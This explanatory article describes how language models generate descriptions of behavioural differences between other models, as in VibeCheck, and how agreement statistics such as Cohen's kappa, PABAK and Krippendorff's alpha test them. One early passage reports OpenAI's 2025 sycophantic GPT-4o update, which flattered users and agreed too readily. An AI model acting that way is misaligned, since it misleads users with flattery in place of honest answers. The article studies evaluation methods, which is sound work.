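# Testing automatically generated descriptions of model behaviour: agreement, separability and predictive accuracy

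## How descriptions of model behaviour are generated, and three tests for them

Two large language models can answer the same questions equally well and still write quite differently. For example, one may make jokes while the other adds warnings. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models to find such differences. A model compares samples of output from two other models and writes short descriptions of how they differ, such as "more formal" or "gives more disclaimers". These descriptions are easy to produce, but a fluent one can still be vague, wrong, or true of too few outputs to matter. Researchers therefore use statistical tests to check whether different raters apply a description in the same way, whether it distinguishes the two models, and whether it predicts anything people care about, such as which answer a user prefers.

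### What fixed benchmarks miss

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures only what its makers thought to test. A fall in accuracy from 75% to 72% shows that something has changed, but not what or why (Dunlap, *So What's the Vibe?*, 2026). Other changes don't affect the score. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one put tables in 13.9% of its answers, against 0.7% for the older. Nobody had documented the shift. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly reports that the ChatGPT version of OpenAI's GPT-4o uses more bold type and emojis than the version offered to programmers.

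Some of the differences that evaluations miss are harmful. In 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and so no measurement to compare with their impression. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the general point that benchmarks written by people can test only for risks that people have already thought of.

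The alternative is to look at the outputs first and decide afterwards what to measure.

### What a descriptor is

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a system that works in this order. It compared models from 2024 or earlier, so its findings about them are now of historical interest, but later tools still follow its design.

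VibeCheck uses a language model to write "vibes", or more neutrally descriptors, which are short texts that each name a way in which models' outputs differ. A typical one is "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly", which names the scale and says what each end means. Raters only need to say which of two texts is friendlier, not how friendly each one is in absolute terms.

The person or language model that makes that comparison is called the judge, and the judge's decision on one pair of outputs is called a verdict. The verdict is 1 if model A's output is higher on the scale, -1 if model B's is, and 0 if neither is. With the tone descriptor, a verdict of 1 means that model A wrote the friendlier answer.

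### From paired outputs to verdicts

VibeCheck starts from triples, each containing a prompt, model A's output and model B's output. Because both models answer the same prompt, a difference in subject matter cannot be mistaken for a difference in style.

The main experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users submit a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, ranked close to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the site, although those two models did better on traditional benchmarks. Dunlap and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama's manner explained its popularity. They pooled its contests against the two rivals, with Llama always as model A.

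In one of these contests, a user asked whether they and the model would be on "squeaking terms" if the user were a mouse. Llama's answer opened with "Ahahaha!" and added a pun about paws. GPT-4's answer earnestly promised to find a way to communicate.

In the proposal step, GPT-4o reads a random sample of 20 triples in batches of five. The prompt asks for differences along specific, mutually exclusive axes that people can easily interpret, with a description of the low and high end of each. GPT-4o typically returns five to ten axes per batch, so the four batches yield about 20 to 40 candidates. Pairs like the one about the mouse suggest "Use of Humor", a descriptor that made the final list and runs from a serious tone to frequent joking. A contrast that stands out in just five pairs may be accidental, so these candidates are only guesses.

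Different batches often produce the same idea in different words, so VibeCheck merges similar candidates. It converts each one into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and groups the neighbours. GPT-4o then removes near-duplicates. Its instructions give "Emotional Tone" and "Empathy" as an example of redundant axes, and "Content Quality" as an example of a bad axis, because nobody can tell what high quality means. Fewer than 20 descriptors remain, and a second pass cuts the list to ten if necessary. The merging is imperfect, since the final Chatbot Arena list contains both "Language and Tone" (professional to friendly) and "Formality Level" (informal to formal), which look like much the same axis reversed.

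VibeCheck uses two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, as judges. Llama-3-70B is also one of the models being compared. Each judge receives the prompt, the two outputs and the descriptor, and names the output that ranks higher on the descriptor, or answers that the two are equal or that the descriptor does not apply. Judge models tend to favour an output because of the order in which the two are shown, so VibeCheck asks each judge twice, swapping the order. If a judge's answer changes with the order, VibeCheck records that judge's verdict as 0.

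VibeCheck then averages the two verdicts and rounds halves away from zero. For humour in the mouse example, the possible outcomes include these:

| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B | Average | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1: Llama's answer is funnier |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1: Llama's answer is funnier |
| 1 | -1 | 0 | 0: no difference |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0: no difference |

One judge's preference is therefore enough for a verdict, provided the other judge does not prefer the opposite answer. A combined 0 is harder to interpret, because it can mean that both answers are equally funny, that humour is irrelevant to the prompt, that the judges chose according to the order in which the answers were shown, or that they preferred opposite answers.

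The two answers in each pair are compared on every descriptor. In the mouse example, Llama's answer ranks higher on humour and friendly tone and lower on formality, so the pair's row for those three descriptors is (1, 1, -1). The classifiers in the later steps use only these rows of numbers, not the text.

### Three criteria and two cut-offs

Dunlap and colleagues ask three things of a useful descriptor, and attach a statistic to each.

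| Criterion | Meaning | Statistic | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Judges agree on which output ranks higher | Cohen's kappa between the two judges | at least 0.2 |
| Differentiating | One model consistently ranks higher than the other | Separability score | at least 0.05 |
| User-aligned | Verdicts predict which output people prefer | Preference prediction accuracy | none |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The separability score is the average verdict over all pairs, and its sign shows only which model has more of the trait. The published results include negative scores as findings (for instance, Llama's answers comment less on ethics), so the cut-off of 0.05 has to apply to the score's absolute value.

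For a whole set of descriptors, VibeCheck also reports model-matching accuracy, which is how often a classifier given only the verdicts correctly identifies the model behind each output. Preference prediction accuracy is how often such a classifier correctly identifies the preferred output.

The first criterion concerns reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, that is, without capturing what it is said to capture. Suppose both judges took every exclamation mark for a joke. They would agree with each other, and if Llama used more exclamation marks than GPT-4, their verdicts would also separate the two models. The "humour" descriptor would then pass both cut-offs without measuring humour. This is a practical concern because checking every descriptor on every pair is expensive, so VibeCheck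 relies on cheap judge models, which Dunlap and colleagues concede are often wrong.

VibeCheck does not filter descriptors on the third criterion. Its proposal prompt asks GPT-4o for differences that give useful insight into the models, so the paper says "we assume these vibes are already aligned with users". The prompt is weak support for that assumption, because GPT-4o can follow it and still name a difference that no user cares about. The paper's own example of a trait that could separate two models without affecting anyone's preference is frequent use of the letter "e". VibeCheck does measure how well the remaining descriptors jointly predict preferences, and how much each contributes, but it does not discard any that fail to predict them.

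### New rounds and held-out data

One round of proposals rarely finds every difference, so VibeCheck repeats the process. After filtering, it fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the verdicts, to predict which model wrote which output. It gives GPT-4o the triples that the classifier gets wrong, together with the current list, and asks for differences that the list does not yet cover. It merges, judges and filters the new candidates as before and adds those that pass to the list. It normally runs three rounds. Beyond three to five, Dunlap and colleagues found no new descriptors that reduced the errors much.

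This loop chooses triples based on errors in predicting which model wrote which response, not errors in predicting preference. The search therefore tends to favour descriptors that tell the models apart, whether or not users care about them.

At the end a further regression picks the ten descriptors that together best identify the model. For Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the result was this list:

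| Descriptor | Low end | High end | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and Tone | professional | enthusiastic, friendly | 0.51 |
| Typographic Emphasis | little or none | bold or italics for key points | 0.64 |
| Interactivity | passive information | questions and suggestions to the user | 0.44 |
| Formatting Completeness | plain text | full formatting | 0.57 |
| Examples and Illustrations | few | several | 0.61 |
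| Use of Humor | serious | frequent humour | 0.62 |
| Use of Personal Pronouns | rare | frequent | 0.32 |
| Ethical Consideration | facts only | comments on ethics | 0.53 |
| Humility | confident, no limits mentioned | admits limits and uncertainty | 0.41 |
| Formality Level | conversational | formal | 0.45 |

Llama's answers were more humorous, used more formatting and gave more examples. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus commented more on ethics and on the limits of their answers.

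A list like this needs to be tested on new examples, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptors to fit particular pairs and the filter then kept those that scored well on the pairs it used. Scores on those pairs will overstate how well the descriptors work. Researchers therefore set aside held-out data, which they use neither to propose nor to select descriptors. VibeCheck splits each dataset into training and test parts, applies the separability cut-off on the training part, and reports its final accuracies on the test part.

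Later work also separates the data used to propose descriptions from the data used to test them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically proposes a description from 20 pairs of responses, then tests it on a separate portion of the data. The judge model is given a single held-out response, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits one model rather than the other. Kempf and colleagues evaluate their descriptions on 500 held-out prompts.

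### Datasets and settings

Chatbot Arena was one of five sources of data. Dunlap and colleagues also analysed its science and writing prompts separately.

| Data | Model A / model B | Training / test pairs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 (answers to the same questions) | humans / GPT-3.5 | 250 / 250 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | Llama-3-70B / GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 839 / 839 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, science and coding | same | 346 / 347 | 3 |
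| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | same | 278 / 277 | 3 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | Command X / TNLG v2 | 444 / 346 | 3 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | GPT-4o / Llama-3-405B | 218 / 218 | 1 |
| COCO (image captions) | GPT-4V / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 323 / 346 | 1 |

Some runs departed from the standard settings. MATH and COCO had one round instead of three, HC3 used 40 triples per round instead of 20, and GPT-4o received the news summaries in batches of two instead of five. For MATH, the comparison covered only problems that both models had solved, so that mistakes would not obscure differences in presentation. Some runs ended with fewer than the maximum of ten descriptors. Only seven passed the separability cut-off on science and coding prompts, and the MATH run ended with five.

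The preference labels for Chatbot Arena are users' votes. The summary, mathematics and caption datasets had no such votes, so GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied simulated preferences. On those three datasets, "user-aligned" therefore means aligned with the two models' choices.

Dunlap and colleagues note that repeated runs of the pipeline can produce different descriptors and different results, and that the proposer may overlook real differences. Later tools have rearranged the steps. Kempf and colleagues' pipeline extracts differences from each pair separately, then clusters them and has a language model summarise each cluster in one sentence of the form "Model A does X more". StringSight, an open-source tool, also extracts and clusters first, and can analyse one model's responses without comparing them with another model's.

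## Cohen's kappa and agreement beyond chance

Observed agreement, or Po, is the simplest measure of whether judges apply a descriptor in the same way. It is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. Some of this agreement is due to chance, and the amount varies from one descriptor to the next. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of the items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

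In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that allows for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is chance agreement, the share of pairs on which the judges would match if each gave verdicts at their usual rates but independently of the other. The numerator is the agreement the judges achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 when the judges agree as often as chance predicts and negative when they agree less often.

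### A worked example

Suppose two judges compare models A and B on humour over 200 pairs of answers. Each verdict is A, B or a tie.

| | Judge 2: A | Judge 2: tie | Judge 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: A | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Judge 1: tie | 15 | 45 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge 1: B | 5 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 70 | 50 | 200 |

The judges agree on the diagonal, so Po = (60 + 45 + 35) / 200 = 0.70.

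Chance agreement depends only on each judge's totals. Each judge says A on 40% of pairs, tie on 35% and B on 25%. If they chose independently, both would say A on 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of pairs, tie on 12.25% and B on 6.25%. These add up to Pe = 0.345.

Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.355 / 0.655 = 0.54. The judges achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The threshold for a good enough kappa is a convention that differs between fields.

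### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. But if one judge says A and the other says B, they contradict each other outright, whereas A against a tie may only mean that one judge needs a bigger difference before naming a winner. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives each kind of disagreement its own weight. It compares the observed disagreement, Do, with the disagreement expected by chance, De:

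weighted kappa = 1 − Do / De

With linear weights, a disagreement between A and B counts as 1, and a disagreement between either of them and a tie counts as 0.5. In the example, one judge picks A or B and the other picks a tie on 50 pairs, and the judges split between A and B on 10, so the observed disagreement is Do = (50 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 200 = 0.175. By chance, the judges would split between A and a tie on 28% of pairs, between B and a tie on 17.5%, and between A and B on 20%. The expected disagreement is therefore De = 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.4275, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.175 / 0.4275 = 0.59.

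The figure is higher than 0.54 because the judges contradict each other outright on only 5% of pairs, a quarter of what chance predicts. Another common scheme squares the distances, so that a disagreement with a tie counts as 0.25, and gives 0.64. Researchers can raise the coefficient by changing the weights, which is a reason to fix them before seeing the verdicts. The weights also assume that a tie lies halfway between A and B, which is doubtful for VibeCheck because a 0 does not always mean that the two answers are equal.

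### Why kappa falls when a trait is rare

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is as well as on how often the judges match. To see this, reduce the judges' task to a yes-or-no decision about whether a trait is present, and compare two sets of 100 cases:

| | Balanced labels | Rare trait |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say yes | 46 | 2 |
| Only judge 1 says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only judge 2 says yes | 4 | 4 |
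| Both judges say no | 46 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

The judges agree on 92% of cases in both columns. When the trait is rare, each judge says yes only 6% of the time, so two judges answering at random at that rate would agree on 88.7% of cases (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94). Perfect agreement would be only 11.3 percentage points above chance, and the judges' actual agreement is 3.3 points above it.

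Chance agreement matters for descriptors because many of the behaviours worth finding are rare. For example, the tables that Kempf and colleagues noticed in Gemini's answers appeared in only about one answer in seven, and a harmful behaviour may be much rarer. When a behaviour is rare, the right verdict on most pairs is "no difference", so two judges can agree nearly all the time without recognising the behaviour when it occurs.

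Kappa can fall in this way even if the judges are just as accurate as before. Suppose each judge is right 96% of the time, whether or not the trait is present, and that their mistakes are independent (an assumption that often fails for language models). They will agree on about 92% of cases however common the trait is, but kappa will be 0.85 if half of the cases have the trait and 0.30 if 2% do.

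If a trait is present in 2% of 1,000 cases, a judge correctly flags about 19 of the 20 cases that have it and wrongly flags about 39 of the other 980. Two-thirds of that judge's positive verdicts are therefore false alarms. The judges are as careful as before, but a "yes" from either of them has become much less trustworthy. Most of the dispute about kappa is about which of these facts an agreement coefficient should reflect.

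### The two paradoxes

The physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti described two awkward results for Cohen's kappa in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with tables of 100 cases.

The prevalence paradox is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. In one table of 100 items, the judges agree on 40 positives and 45 negatives, so agreement is 85% and kappa is 0.70. In another table of 100 items, they agree on 80 positives and 5 negatives, so agreement is still 85%, but kappa is 0.32.

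The bias paradox is that kappa can be higher when the judges differ more in how often they say yes. Here the agreement is 60% in both tables:

| | Similar habits | Different habits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where one judge says yes | 60 | 60 |
| Cases where the other judge says yes | 70 | 30 |
| Chance agreement | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Judges who see the trait at different rates would match less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa. Here kappa doubles, even though one judge now sees the trait twice as often as the other. This gap could mean that the descriptor's wording doesn't specify how much humour is enough to count, which is the sort of vagueness an agreement test should detect.

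Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds. Observed and chance agreement come from the same verdicts, so judges with different habits also have fewer opportunities to agree. They compare the judges to two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The analysts will often disagree, but when they agree, their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists. Cohen's kappa takes account of this. To judge whether new judges would reproduce the verdicts, Artstein and Poesio recommend coefficients that count different habits fully as disagreement.

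### PABAK and AC1

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report separate figures for agreement on positive and negative verdicts. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positives the two judges gave. In the rare-trait table it is 2 × 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33, while negative agreement is 0.96. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also recommends this pair, on the grounds that it is the most informative for doctors.

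Byrt, Bishop and Carlin wanted to keep a single number, and in 1993 they proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two labels it is 2Po − 1, which is what kappa would be if both judges said yes half the time. PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a different scale. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares AI findings with radiologists' on chest X-rays, objects that this adjustment discards useful information, because very few diseases are present in half of all patients.

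Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, it uses 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of positive verdicts. This value is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the trait becomes rarer, while Cohen's Pe grows. Gwet's chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, from AgreeStat, presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

The argument for replacing kappa is that its model of chance is unrealistic. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that two experts may call most cases positive because most cases are positive, and Cohen's formula cannot distinguish that from two people guessing "positive" most of the time. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, even suggest that Gwet's AC1 might always be the appropriate choice.

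Zec and colleagues' main evidence comes from three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. On that question, the evaluators agreed on 84% of trials, yet kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which Zec and colleagues considered the plausible figure.

But the counts in the same paper support kappa. One evaluator never chose "community", another chose it four times and the third six times. All three agreed on 48 trials, so the four and the six can have had only one trial in common. Nine trials were therefore labelled "community" by at least one evaluator, one of them by two evaluators and none by all three. An AC1 of 0.88 does not show how little the evaluators agreed on this category.

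### Low kappa as a true warning

Artstein and Poesio call low kappa values on skewed data "justified". A reliable judge must be able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, judges can agree often, and even be right often, without distinguishing them, so reliability should be tested by whether they agree on the rare category.

When a trait is rare and both judges assign it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one judge's positive cases that the other judge also called positive. In the rare-trait table, that share is 2 out of 6, or 0.33. The exact formula subtracts a correction of 4/94, which gives a kappa of 0.29.

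To see what the alternatives miss, add two judges who never read the answers and say yes at random 6% of the time:

| | Balanced labels | Rare trait | Rare trait, random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.887 |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

On average, the random judges would score 0.87 on AC1, more than the careful judges in the balanced column. AC1 isn't wrong, but it measures something different from kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's point that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than correcting the same estimate. Verbal labels devised for kappa, such as "substantial", therefore do not apply to AC1. Kappa and positive agreement are better measures of whether judges can pick out the answers that show the behaviour, which is what matters for a descriptor.

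Kappa does have a weakness with rare traits, because it then depends on very few cases. If the judges in the rare-trait table had agreed on two more of the 100 cases, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have been 0.47 instead of 0.29. In Zec and colleagues' example, the 95% interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1. A low value from a small sample may therefore mean only that there is too little evidence to judge.

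Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, advises collecting a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. For a trait that each judge sees in 6% of cases, that takes about 1,400 cases (5 / 0.06²). The largest VibeCheck training set had 839 pairs. Researchers can reduce the number needed by including more prompts likely to bring out the behaviour, but kappa will then measure agreement on that enriched sample and not in ordinary use.

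Recent work with model judges handles this problem differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed by design, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. All three can be high even when judges rarely recognise the trait. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that skewed labels can depress kappa, but reports it alongside raw agreement, which lets readers see when the two diverge.

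### A case from 2025

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small language models to judge medical chatbots' answers. The questions included whether an answer suggested something like a laboratory test or a specialist referral ("Resource") and whether it recommended self-care at home ("Manage").

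| Judges | Resource: agreement | Resource: kappa | Manage: agreement | Manage: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 | 31.08% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 | 24.68% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 | 79.00% | 0.480 |

On Resource, all three pairs of judges agree at least 96% of the time, but two of the kappas are zero. Liu and colleagues explain that the models marked nearly every answer "no" and did not agree on which few to mark "yes".

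The published figures are consistent with Llama having given every answer the same verdict on Resource, and likewise on Manage. Kappa is always zero when one judge's verdict never varies, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. If Llama's verdict on Resource was always no, its 97.58% agreement with OLMo is the share of answers that OLMo marked no, so OLMo marked 2.42% yes. By the same reasoning, Qwen marked 3.78% yes. At those rates, OLMo and Qwen would agree on 93.98% of answers by chance, and their observed agreement of 96.24% gives a kappa of 0.375, exactly the published value. The same calculation reproduces the published 0.480 on Manage if Llama's verdict on that question was always yes.

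Llama's verdicts therefore carried essentially no information on either question, even though a pair that includes Llama has the highest raw agreement in the table. OLMo's and Qwen's verdicts on Resource did overlap more than chance would explain. About 1.2% of answers received a yes from both models, which is half of OLMo's positives and a third of Qwen's. Raw agreement is almost the same for this pair (96.24%) as for Llama and Qwen (96.22%), but kappa distinguishes the two pairs.

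### More judges, changing judges and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed judges who both assess every item. Three related coefficients cover other arrangements, and their names often cause confusion.

Scott's pi (1955) is also for two judges, but it calculates chance agreement from their pooled verdicts instead of from each judge's own totals, and so treats the judges as interchangeable. Pi equals kappa when the judges have identical totals, as in the 200-pair example, and is lower otherwise. In the tables that illustrate the bias paradox, kappa is 0.13 for the judges with similar habits and 0.26 for those with different habits, while pi is 0.12 and 0.19. The difference between the tables is smaller with pi, but it remains because the pooled verdicts are also more evenly balanced in the table with different habits.

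Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Agreement on an item is the share of pairs of judges who give the same verdict. If three judges say A, A and tie, one of the three pairs matches, so agreement is 1/3. Po is the average over all items, and Pe again comes from the pooled verdicts. Every item needs the same number of verdicts, but the judges can differ from item to item.

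Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these coefficients. Like weighted kappa, it has the form 1 − Do / De, with a distance that measures how serious each disagreement is, but it pools the judges' verdicts and includes a correction for small samples. With unordered labels and plenty of data, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa. For the 200 pairs it is 0.543, compared with 0.542 for Cohen's kappa. Its practical advantage is that items can have different numbers of verdicts, as long as each has at least two.

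Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches the coefficients to the designs common in AI evaluation:

| Judges | Verdicts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed judges, every item | unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed judges, every item | ordered labels | weighted kappa, or alpha with ordinal distances |
| Three or more, every item | unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa |
| Changing judges, same number per item | unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa |
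| Three or more, every item | ratings or scores | alpha with a suitable distance |
| Number of verdicts varies, or some are missing | any | alpha |

Researchers often ignore these distinctions. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no chance-corrected coefficient. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

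If both judges find no difference on any pair, Pe is 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0). This will happen with descriptors of traits that never occur in the sample. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) note in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* that one undefined kappa also makes any average that includes it undefined.

The other case is a judge who answers that the descriptor does not apply. That answer should be a label of its own, and only verdicts that a judge failed to return should count as missing. Alpha can be calculated either way, but if "does not apply" is coded as missing, alpha does not measure disagreement about when the descriptor applies. For example, if one judge says that A is funnier and the other says that humour is irrelevant to the prompt, the comparison has only one verdict left and drops out of the calculation.

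## What the conventional cut-offs for kappa mean

VibeCheck keeps a descriptor if its two judges reach a kappa of 0.2, while many researchers who label texts by hand expect 0.8. Most cut-offs in use go back to three sources written for different purposes.

### Where the scales come from

One of the most widely used sets of labels for kappa comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called values below 0 "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent names for their results, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" but useful as "benchmarks" for discussing one example.

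In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, which gave kappas of 0.208 and 0.297. Both values would pass VibeCheck's cut-off, but Landis and Koch concluded that the diagnostic criteria, as the two doctors used them, were not very distinct. Kappa rose to 0.596 and 0.789 only when Landis and Koch also counted neighbouring classes as agreement.

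Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace Krippendorff's figure of 0.80 to his 1980 textbook, where he observed that in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the coding's reliability is below 0.8. Carletta applied the rule to language research in 1996, assuming that kappa was similar enough to Krippendorff's alpha. Researchers in that field came to treat 0.8 as a guarantee of quality and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable.

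Krippendorff's later advice is more explicit. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a manual for text-analysis software, he recommends rejecting data if alpha is below 0.667 and, in most cases, treating data as reliable if alpha is at least 0.800. He also recommends a stricter cut-off if a mistake could endanger someone's life.

McHugh (2012), writing for health researchers in *Interrater reliability*, considered Landis and Koch's "substantial" and "moderate" labels too generous. (She attributed their bands to Cohen.) Her own labels are "none" up to 0.20, "minimal" from 0.21, "weak" from 0.40, "moderate" from 0.60, "strong" from 0.80 and "almost perfect" above 0.90. In her view, "any kappa below 0.60 indicates inadequate agreement among the raters".

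McHugh's main statistical argument is that kappa resembles a correlation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that another explains, so she squares kappa to estimate the share of the data that is reliable. By this method, a kappa of 0.60 implies that only 36% of the data is reliable. But Landis and Koch point out that kappa corresponds to an intraclass correlation, which is already a share of variance and does not need squaring. McHugh's worked example also gives inconsistent results. Two raters agree on 94% of 222 cases, with a kappa of 0.85. Squaring kappa gives an estimate that 72% of the data is reliable, but she interprets the raw agreement to mean that 94% of the same data is correct.

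Her practical argument, that unreliable data in health care can lead to changes in treatment that harm patients, is stronger. It supports a high cut-off for medical research, but not necessarily for a list of stylistic differences between chatbots.

The same kappa therefore gets quite different descriptions:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh | Krippendorff's rule, applied to kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
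| 0.20 | slight | none | reject |
| 0.32 | fair | minimal | reject |
| 0.54 | moderate | weak | reject |
| 0.64 | substantial | moderate | reject |
| 0.70 | substantial | moderate | tolerable |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | strong | reliable |

Other scales often use different names for the same kappa. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed two vets' decisions about whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The vets' kappa for left eyes was 0.18, which is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on two others. For right eyes it was 0.91, which is "almost perfect", "very good" or "excellent", depending on the scale.

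Dunlap and colleagues justify VibeCheck's minimum kappa of 0.2 by saying that lower values indicate "a weak agreement among judges", but they cite no scale for this. The threshold matches Landis and Koch's boundary between "slight" and "fair" agreement, but on McHugh's scale "weak" agreement begins at 0.40.

### What a kappa of 0.2 amounts to

Raw agreement is easier to picture than a label. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement needed to reach a given value:

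Po = Pe + kappa × (1 − Pe)

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.2 requires 60% agreement. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 33%, so the same kappa requires only 47%. Judges would reach these rates if they reliably agreed on a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

Kappa also corresponds roughly to a level of accuracy. Suppose there are two balanced labels, both judges are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 72% of the time, both will be right on about 52% of pairs and both wrong on about 8%, so they will agree on about 60% and kappa will be about 0.2.

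| Kappa | Raw agreement, two balanced labels | Raw agreement, three equally common labels | Accuracy of each judge, two balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 47% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 73% | 89% |
| 0.667 | 83% | 78% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 87% | 95% |

VibeCheck's judges choose among three verdicts, so a descriptor can pass the kappa cut-off even if the judges disagree on more than half of the pairs. When one verdict dominates, the judges must agree more often for a descriptor to pass.

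A minimum kappa of 0.2 removes descriptors that the judges apply almost at random, but it gives little reason to trust their verdict on any particular pair.

### Stricter cut-offs for VibeCheck's descriptors

The ten descriptors that VibeCheck found for Llama-3-70B on Chatbot Arena all have kappas above 0.2. The kappas range from 0.32 to 0.64 and average 0.51. A generic list of ten traits, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any of the answers, also averages 0.51.

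A cut-off of 0.4 has some precedent in medicine. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* mentions it as a proposed minimum for clinical tests, but notes that tests with lower kappas may still be useful. Nine of the ten descriptors reach 0.4, all except the use of personal pronouns (0.32). Only typographic emphasis (0.64), humour (0.62) and examples (0.61) reach McHugh's minimum of 0.6, and none reaches Krippendorff's 0.667.

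The results are similar for VibeCheck's other datasets. This table counts how many of the published descriptors would survive each cut-off:

| Data | Published (all pass 0.2) | Pass 0.4 | Pass 0.6 | Pass 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Chatbot Arena, science and coding | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
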